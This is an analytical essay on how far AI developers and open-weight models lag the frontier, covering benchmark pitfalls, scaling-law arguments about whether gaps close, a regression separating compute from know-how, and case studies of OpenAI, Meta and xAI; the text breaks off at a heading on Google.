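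The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which has no official ECI score. scaling01 estimates its score at 161, which would have put Anthropic first from 7 April and shortened OpenAI's last lead in the table to 33 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 then scored 160 in June, slightly more than any model in the table, and OpenAI was ahead again by September with GPT-6 Astra's 167. These changes are inconsistent with any one developer having a dominant lead, at least in benchmark scores.

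### Errors and their direction

Training towards benchmarks makes a follower look closer than it is. A developer can practise on questions like those in a public test, or fail to remove the test itself from its training text. In *How far behind are open models*, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI found an even larger difference. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old, against eight months on CAISI's own selection. These are some of CAISI's results:

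| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (public mathematics contest) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (largely secret reasoning puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (secret programming tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But the secret tests also measure different skills from the public ones, which may explain some of the difference. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, likewise suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 for benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. He co-founded Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor, and offers this as an impression.

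Private tests can instead make the lag look longer than it is. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag CAISI reported, though, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented chips and first reproduced one of the developer's own results.

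When models get unequal token budgets for answering, the measured lag can come out too short or too long. Kimi K3's published scores used its maximum effort, which by Mowshowitz's account typically takes many more tokens than its rivals use in similar tests. This makes K3 look closer to the frontier. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it retried its failed tasks with up to 10 million tokens. At the paper's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the lag the paper reports for an open-weight model. Some of the gain may come from the second try itself.

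The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts with different models. In UK AISI's network test, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. A comparison at equal token budgets therefore leaves out the extra attempts that a user could afford with the cheaper model.

Unreleased models hide part of the leader's advantage. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days later. Followers also delay releases, so only the difference in waiting time matters. If the leader waits three months and a follower waits one, the lag between their public releases is two months shorter than the real lag. scaling01 suggests that American developers test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the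 real lag.

On saturated tests, where the best models already get nearly everything right, the difference in points looks small and the lag is almost meaningless. On the mathematics contest in the table above, DeepSeek V4 Pro ties with GPT-5.5, so its lag is zero. When several generations of models score between 93 and 96 percent, one more correct answer can shift the lag by months. In July 2026, Mozilla announced that the performance gap between open and closed models had narrowed to "just 3%". A gap of that size could mean very little or almost half a year, depending on how close the scores are to the ceiling and how fast they are rising.

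Open weights also help only those who can run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. The lag is therefore longer than the published figure for a hospital that must keep its data on its own machines, but not for a customer who can rent the same model from a hosting company.

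### Reading a claim that "X is N months behind"

1. Identify the two models and the dates. Staff access, an announcement and a public release can be months apart, so both models need the same kind of date.
2. Check whether the lag applies to release day or is an average over time. A release-day lag grows by one day for every day without a better model from the follower.
3. Find out who chose the tests, whether the questions were public and whether the best models already score close to 100 percent. If all the tests were public, the true lag may be nearly twice as long.
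4. Compare how many tokens each model could use, and what they cost.
5. Convert the lag into points or a ratio of task lengths at the current rate of progress. If the source gives both a lag and a score difference that don't match, look for a lenient definition of catching up.
6. Compare the lag with the period for which the lead has to last, such as the time A needs to earn back the cost of training.

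## Deciding whether a gap will close or last

A lag of six months today could shrink to nothing or grow to several years. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will close most of the gap, even if the leader's spending keeps growing and the follower's does not. All three later helped to correct this argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which showed that the same two developers can converge on one measure of performance and diverge on another.

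### A follower on a fixed budget

The "meek" developer in the original argument spends the same amount on training every year. Its effective compute still grows about 3.9-fold a year, because each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as many operations and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The leader benefits from the same hardware and methods but also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

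Reducible loss falls as a power of compute, so after t years

gap in loss = K × [(1.4 × 2.8)^(−αt) − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−αt)]

K is the reducible loss that both developers start with, and α is the exponent for compute in the scaling law. The gap is zero at first because both start with the same compute. It grows as the leader pulls ahead, then shrinks because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the follower still has plenty. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the time of the peak:

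peak time = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α × ln 3.57) ≈ 0.52 / α years

With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. With 0.057, close to what Kaplan and colleagues found, it peaks after about 9 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for small models, which puts the peak at 5.6 years. The exponent affects only the timing. Whatever its value, the follower has removed about half of its reducible loss at the peak, and the leader about three quarters. The gap then shrinks more slowly than it grew. Even with the Chinchilla exponent, it takes another six years to fall to half its peak.

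Developer A starts with ten times B's compute, so its lead peaks sooner. If B's budget stays fixed and A's grows at the leader's rate, A's lead in loss rises from 0.043 to a peak of 0.050 after a year and a half, then falls to about 0.016 after ten years. By then A would be using more than three million times as much compute as B.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The amount is inversely proportional to the gap. At 95 percent confidence, the judge needs about 60 tokens to tell A's model from B's today and about 170 after ten years. Either way a paragraph or two is enough, so the models would still be distinguishable after a decade. The ten-year figure is highly speculative, however, because A's training run would take about 10³³ FLOP and nobody knows whether the scaling law holds that far.

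### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate their correction with two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. No model can get more than 100 percent right, so this engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second wants to hand over the longest task a model can complete with a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so a larger model can remain more useful to this engineer indefinitely.

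Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had already argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that big spenders keep their advantage unless performance nears a ceiling. Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but it also lets big spenders reach a higher one. For instance, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Programs that read handwritten digits are already near a ceiling. They have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, which leaves a leader little room to improve.

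Fogelson and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. It covers any measure that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. The theorem addresses whether the gap between two developers on such a measure eventually shrinks to zero when one developer's compute grows by a larger factor each year than the other's.

A gap eventually closes if the measure has a ceiling, because both scores keep rising towards the same limit. The same is true of loss, which falls towards a floor.

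If the measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The theorem also assumes that this growth eventually follows a regular pattern.) The natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 2.64 a year for the leader and 1.37 for the follower, so the difference between the two logarithms widens every year, while their ratio approaches 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, which approaches 0.66. The gap therefore levels off on a measure proportional to log log C and closes on one that grows more slowly.

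Hardly any real measure grows that slowly without eventually stopping. Training compute C must be squared, for example from 10²⁶ to 10⁵² FLOP, to raise log log C by 0.69. All the measures without a ceiling that Fogelson and colleagues discuss grow faster than log log C, so in practice the main question is whether a measure has a ceiling.

### One difference, several gaps

Whether a measure has a ceiling can depend on how somebody writes down the same result. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and the model's reducible loss per token is L. If mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT), and when errors are rare

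error rate ≈ L × T

The error rate then falls in proportion to the reducible loss. It cannot go below zero, so a fixed difference in spending growth stops mattering in the end. But an engineer may instead count the nines of reliability, with 99 percent as two nines and 99.9 percent as three:

number of nines = log₁₀(1 / error rate)

This number has no upper limit. Under the Chinchilla law, it rises by 0.155 with every tenfold increase in compute, no matter how reliable the model already is.

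The table starts with an error rate per step of 10 percent for B and 7 percent for A. Both developers then increase their compute a millionfold, so A still has ten times as much as B.

| Measure | A's lead now | A's lead later |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly | 3 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Number of nines | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Longest task completed half the time | 3 steps | 25 steps |

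These results are equally correct. A's lead almost disappears on single steps, stays the same in nines and grows about eightfold in task length. But A's longest task is still about 1.4 times as long as B's, so the lead in task length hardly changes as a ratio.

Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, the longest task a model can complete doubles from one step to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 as its accuracy per step rises from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and then 96 percent.

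Fogelson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using METR's time horizons. In their model, a leader and a fixed-budget follower both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and the follower advances along the leader's path at 55 percent of the leader's speed. The leader's advantage in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to 13 points by early 2030. Over the same period, the gap in time horizon grows from about 6 hours to more than 300. They call these figures stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and they used METR's older doubling time of seven months, although recent progress has been faster.

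But a gap in hours is not necessarily a gap in usefulness. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no scale of AI ability has a natural unit. Its example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress if measured in hours, but was ordinary if measured in doublings. The time horizon would also stop separating A from B if both could finish tasks of any length, even if one still worked faster or better. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expects an AI with fully general abilities to have such an infinite horizon.

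### A fixed advantage and a growing one

People who claim that scale secures a lasting lead often mean that one developer always has more compute than its rival, not that the ratio between them keeps growing. Suppose A starts with ten times as much compute as B, and both multiply their spending by 3.57 each year, so that A always has ten times as much.

A's lead in loss then shrinks from the start, halving about every 1.7 years. On a scale that is linear in the logarithm of compute, the lead stays the same, because a tenfold advantage in compute is always worth the same number of points. Such scales are common. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that combined many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, much as the ECI does, and found that this measure rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

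If the ECI's 15 points a year came entirely from 14-fold growth in effective compute, each tenfold increase would be worth about 13 points. A would lead B by 13 points this year and still in ten years. The gap would widen only if the ratio of A's compute to B's grew. If B's budget stayed fixed while A's grew 3.57-fold a year, A's lead would increase by about 7 points a year.

The lag in months is simpler because it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. B reaches A's present level once B's effective compute grows tenfold. This takes 10.5 months if B's spending grows as fast as A's. If B's budget stays fixed, it takes 20 months, and each further year of A's growth adds about 11 months to the lag. A's lead in loss can therefore shrink while the lag in months grows.

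Measured lags are mostly shorter than 10.5 months and have not grown by anything like 11 months a year, so real followers don't behave like the model's meek developer. Many of them also raise their spending, and they have ways of catching up that the model leaves out.

### Testing the assumptions

Some improvements in methods help more at large scale, so even those that everyone knows about probably don't help every developer equally, as the original argument assumed they would. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating from such results to larger models, the study estimates that the known improvements from 2012 to 2023 reduced the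 compute needed by a factor of about 3,400 at the compute levels of 2023. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they might have reduced it by a factor of only 20.

A rough interpolation between the two figures gives 2.3 times as much benefit for each tenfold difference in compute, over 11 years. A's effective compute would then grow about 8 percent a year faster than B's, which is small beside a 14-fold annual increase. A leader with a million times the follower's compute would gain much more. The estimate is fragile because the largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters and most of the difference comes from one design change.

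Developers can also keep methods secret. If the improvements that reach the follower make its training only 1.4 times as efficient each year, instead of 2.8 times, the gap in loss peaks after 4.5 years instead of 3.3 and is nearly twice as large at its peak. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some shared progress is enough to close the gap in the long run, but for a company that has to earn back its costs within a few years, the size and timing of the peak matter more than whether the gap eventually closes.

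A second assumption is that both models learn to predict the same, unchanging distribution of text. Reinforcement learning breaks with this, and it also casts doubt on the idea that both developers face the same ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share they solved:

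gain = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve's forecast for 100,000 hours closely matched the outcome.

The ceiling, however, depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Other changes mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. If A knew about the precision fix and B did not, A would keep a lead of 9 percentage points on these problems, whatever B spent on further training. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when both developers follow the same curve. In this case the better recipe is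 public, so B can use it too.

Larger models also had higher ceilings, an advantage B cannot copy as easily. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss before reinforcement learning predicted its ceiling, but there was enough data to check this only for a model with 20 million parameters. If this also holds for large models, A's lower loss gives it a higher ceiling at first, and the two ceilings converge as the gap in loss closes.

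Steady growth in spending is the assumption most likely to fail, since no company can multiply its budget by 3.57 every year for long. But convergence on measures with a ceiling does not require such growth. Fogelson and colleagues proved that their classification also holds if compute grows much more slowly, as a power of time, though convergence then takes longer. If A's spending multiplied by only 1.3 a year, roughly the rate implied by the increase from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, a fixed-budget follower starting level with A would fall behind by at most 6 percent of the initial reducible loss, instead of 24 percent.

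A slowdown in compute growth might hurt followers too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that developers find better methods mainly by running experiments, so progress in methods depends on growth in compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimate that AI will reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

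If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the 2.8-fold annual gain that lets a follower with a fixed budget catch up comes partly from the leaders' growing budgets, and it would shrink if those budgets stopped growing. As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, levelling off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between compute and time horizons, but not the assumption that experiments rather than researchers limit progress. Their model also rules out the possibility that AI systems will speed up research without more compute.

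### Choosing a measure for the use

Much routine coding has a practical ceiling, since a correct fix for a small bug can't be improved much. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* retells programmer Simon Willison's story of asking Anthropic's Fable to fix a minor display fault. The model built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, but the fix changed only two lines of code. Raffel finds it hard to imagine better models bringing great benefits in areas where current ones already help a lot. For routine coding, the right measures are price and the success rate on typical tasks, and A's advantage should fade. A company that wants to hand over a month-long project needs to measure how long a task each model can complete, and there A's advantage can last.

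Some dangers in cybersecurity depend on whether a model reaches a fixed threshold. Once a cheap model can reliably reproduce a known software vulnerability, the existence of a better model makes little difference to the victim. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, so there is a maximum score that trailing models should eventually reach. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson see the period before other models catch up as a "governance window" in which regulators can develop safety standards while only a few organisations have the strongest models. Lynch told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

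Real attackers face defenders who improve as well, and then relative strength matters more than any fixed threshold. Ratings in games such as chess show the difference. If each player's strength is a number, then

probability that A wins = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose strength is proportional to compute, and A has ten times as much compute as B. As their compute grows, both will soon win nearly every game against a human champion, whose strength hardly changes, so the gap between their results closes. But A will still win 10 out of 11 games against B for as long as it keeps its tenfold advantage. If cyber conflict is like the contest between A and B, a defender with the better model could stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it could find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They add that a defender with more compute can run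 more copies of its model, which helps even after the models' abilities have converged. But attack and defence may require different abilities. In biology, a very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped to design.

The effect of export controls on AI chips depends on the same distinction. When an ability has a ceiling, the controls can delay a rival but not keep it behind forever if the rival's effective compute keeps growing. Where relative strength matters, the gap could last as long as the controls work.

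Research includes tasks with a practical ceiling and tasks without one. Reading papers, running standard analyses and checking known results have ceilings, so a follower's model should eventually do them about as well as the leader's. But harder open problems will probably always remain, and longer projects become possible as time horizons grow. Research also rewards being first. If A's model proves a theorem a month before B's could have, B gets little credit for catching up. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such contests, in which a tiny advantage can win the whole reward. A could therefore keep getting most of the credit even after the gap between the two models became too small for any benchmark to detect, as long as chance did not decide the close races.

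## Separating the effect of compute from that of know-how

The comparison between A and B has so far assumed that both are equally skilled. Real developers differ in skill. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI overtook xAI's Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the compute. Know-how here means everything that lets a developer get a better model from the same compute, including using better training text. Researchers can try to separate the two effects by comparing hundreds of models statistically, or by looking at how good the biggest spenders' models turned out to be.

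### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had the training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and they fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

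The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is zero at a score of 50 percent and 2.2 at 90 percent, and it has no upper limit. Going from 98 to 99 percent raises it much more than going from 50 to 51. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. If B's model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, A's should answer about 84 percent, all else being equal.

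The period effect is the same for all models released in one of three stretches of nine to twelve months, and it captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect is the same for all of a company's models. Mertens and colleagues call it the company's secret sauce. Ten major developers have their own, and the others fall into three groups by size. The model effect is whatever remains. Any of these effects can be expressed as extra compute:

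equivalent compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Shared progress raised the log-odds by 0.69 between the first period and the last, the same gain as multiplying compute by 7.5. The estimate for the middle period was already 0.70, so methods that everybody shared seem to have added nothing to MMLU-Pro scores after mid-2024.

The table converts some of the developer effects in the same way. Each figure compares a company with small developers, and the ranges follow from the published standard errors.

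| Developer | Estimated efficiency | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | 41 to 92 |
| xAI | 13 times | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 times | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 times | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 times | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 times | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | 0.6 to 8 |

Nvidia and Microsoft, the two most efficient developers in the study, have never held first place. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have, but the ranges for their estimates are so wide that the regression doesn't show whether they had any company-specific efficiency advantage. The regression includes few of their models, and most of those are large, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the company from that of its compute.

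The same developer can also train models that differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for company and period. If these differences follow a bell curve and developers A and B are equally skilled, B's model will beat A's about one time in eight, even if A used ten times as much compute.

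Mertens and colleagues divided the variation in scores among its causes with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation, developers for 14 percent and shared progress for about 7 percent, and the remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. Among the major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45 percent.

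### Compute at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found this by breaking down the scores of the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2 percent), and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6 percent). They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent, which were Google's Flan-UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

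| Change in log-odds due to | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which lowered the total improvement. Among models scoring about 15 percent, compute fell 50-fold while scores rose slightly. Better methods made up the difference, with shared and private ones contributing about equally. Know-how thus mostly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, while more compute produced new ones.

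The 80 to 90 percent is compute's share of a model's whole score, not of the gap between two rivals, and it depends on the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce the study's figures of 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5 if one counts compute from 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of B's budget. If one counts from B's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, compute's share of GPT-4.5's score would be about two thirds. Compute may explain almost none of the gap between two frontier developers with similar budgets.

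The coefficient of 0.79 also averages over models that behave differently. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median amount of compute. Ten times the compute tripled the odds of a correct answer in the half with less compute (a coefficient of 1.096), but raised them by only 60 percent in the half with more (0.467). At the rate for the half with more compute, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points of improvement. If model effects vary as much as before, B's chance of beating A rises to one in four.

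The lower figure looks like diminishing returns to compute, beyond those near the benchmark's ceiling, which the log-odds already allow for. But it could also result from measurement error. Most of the uncertain compute figures belong to large closed models, and random errors in those figures make the effect of compute look weaker than it is. With only 61 models in each half, there are too few to tell the two explanations apart. Both affect A, because its lead depends on the coefficient for large models.

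### What the regression counts as know-how

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times parameters times tokens, so a token of spam counts as much as a token from a textbook. Data quality has no term of its own. The gain from better data appears as shared progress if all developers learn to filter better, in the developer effect if one company has better text, and in the model effect if the text was prepared for a single model. If a company's models learned twice as much per token because of better text, the company would look twice as efficient. Data quality could explain much of the 61-fold and 41-fold differences, but Mertens and colleagues didn't estimate how much.

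A company can also look efficient if it trained its model on a larger model's output, because the larger model's compute isn't counted. Epoch AI notes this difficulty in defining training compute. A developer would also look efficient if its training text contained MMLU-Pro questions.

Some know-how depends on compute, because developers find better methods by running experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which figures for the final training run leave out. The regression therefore counts the effect of this spending as secret sauce. To estimate the value of repeated attempts, suppose A trains ten models of B's size and releases the best one. If the model effects in the study were pure luck, the best of ten would on average be as good as a typical model with 9 times the compute, nearly the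 same gain as from a single run ten times as large. The real gain would be smaller, because part of the variation comes from developers deliberately specialising their models.

The effects of compute and methods may not be separable even in principle. The regression assumes that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. But *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the research that compared LSTMs with transformers, attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains, extrapolated to the largest models of 2025, to the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, whose benefits grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods improve a model only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit them. A developer that stopped adding compute would then soon stagnate, however good its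 ideas, and progress could not be divided into a share due to compute and a share due to methods.

Mertens and colleagues checked whether the coefficient on compute rose over time, as it should if new methods favour large models. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the increases were well within the margin of error. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale simply because they were scaling up at the time, in which case a shortage of compute would have led them to other ideas.

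### Weak points in the data

OpenAI and other closed developers don't publish the size of their models, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they call very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is probably far too high, because Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ and expects that GPT-4.5 used slightly less. If GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the coefficient stays the same, compute still explains 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

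Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates and again found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, to which they assign about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, at about 3 × 10²⁴, a twentieth as much. The formula appears to have counted all of V3's parameters, although the model uses only a fraction of them for each token. With the lower figure, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 to DeepSeek V3. Correcting the figures for every such model would probably raise the coefficient, so a quarter is probably too low, but the repeated analysis still supports their finding much less than it seems to.

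The 809 models are not independent either. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and 770 of those on the study's main leaderboard derive from 211 base models. The main results also rest on one benchmark. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, at about 73 percent. But shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, and the spread between models from one developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Developers had probably worked specifically on mathematics.

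The largest gap in the study by Mertens and colleagues is the absence of reasoning models. They left out ten because they did not know how much compute these models used while answering. With the ten included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The data ends in March 2025, and nearly all frontier models since then have been reasoning models. The only evidence for this later period comes from individual companies.

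### OpenAI against itself

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are useful to compare because OpenAI made both within half a year. It meant GPT-4.5 to be a tenfold jump over GPT-4. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the training had to run across several. OpenAI then charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times the price of its smaller GPT-4o.

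In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tymychow estimated the return to compute from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as this trend predicted for a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute, or slightly better. It was still a disappointment. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

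Epoch AI explains how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training (learning to predict text) as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieved what had taken $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI used the new methods on a smaller model because it was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models, and applying them to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

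So OpenAI had put most of the compute into the stage with the lower return, rather than hit a limit on what compute can do. Its total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run shrank. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra did use more, at nearly 10²⁷ operations. Astra also put OpenAI back on top of the ECI. In late November 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found the leading companies tied at 62 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, unless Anthropic's model ran at its most expensive setting.

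### Meta

Meta has had mixed results with large budgets. In 2024 it trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a conservative recipe that it published in detail, and came close to the best models. Compute and competent engineering were enough to get near the frontier. Its next large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but, as Epoch AI notes, did not clearly outperform the best rivals.

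Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) blames dysfunction and constant changes of leadership, and saw no obvious reason in the second quarter of 2026 to think that Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model. Meta's newer Muse models have made that judgment look too harsh. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*, Muse Wonder scored 50 on the Intelligence Index when the best model scored 59. It beat that model on a private test of long office tasks. Meta also competes in the low-priced part of the market. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Muse Ember, which is meant for repetitive work, costs $0.10 per million input tokens. Meta plans about $175 billion in capital spending for the year and is competitive, but it has not yet led.

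### xAI

No company has put more computing power in one place than xAI, which became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX in February 2026. Its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had computing power equal to about 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips in early November, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). Musk expects it to hold about 1.2 million newer Blackwell chips by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

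xAI's results have been erratic. It fell behind after Grok 4's 29 days in first place in 2025, then recovered quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August 2026, level with OpenAI's best model at the time, two points behind Anthropic's and 23 points above Grok 4.3. By the end of October, on a revised and harder index, Grok 4.7 scored 34 against the leader's 59. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but the distance to the leader clearly grew, although Grok 4.7 beat that leader on the test of office tasks.

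Musk concedes in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 falls short of Claude Opus 5.5. He predicts, without evidence, that Grok 5 will surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that he had renamed his engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

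Several things went wrong at once. Second Thoughts mentions a steady loss of key staff. Musk says xAI had to rewrite its reinforcement learning software, and in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, he says the fine-tuning examples needed a lot of cleaning. Poor data was part of the missing know-how here, and more chips would not have fixed it.

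Still, xAI is a weaker test of training compute than the size of its data centres suggests. The chips it rents to Anthropic don't train Grok, and nobody outside xAI knows how much compute went into its latest models. In the regression, xAI looks slightly more efficient than OpenAI, but the margin of error is huge and the data ends before Grok 4. xAI's problems may have begun after that data ends, or they may show up less on MMLU-Pro than in practical use.

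### Google

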